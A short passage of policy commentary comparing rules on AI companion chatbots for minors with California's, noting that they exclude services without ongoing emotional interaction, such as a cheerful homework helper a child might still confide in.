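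These rules come closer than California's to addressing the warm, relational style that adolescents found more human-like and likeable. They exclude services that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction, so a cheerful homework helper may not be covered, even though a child who finds it kind might confide in it too.
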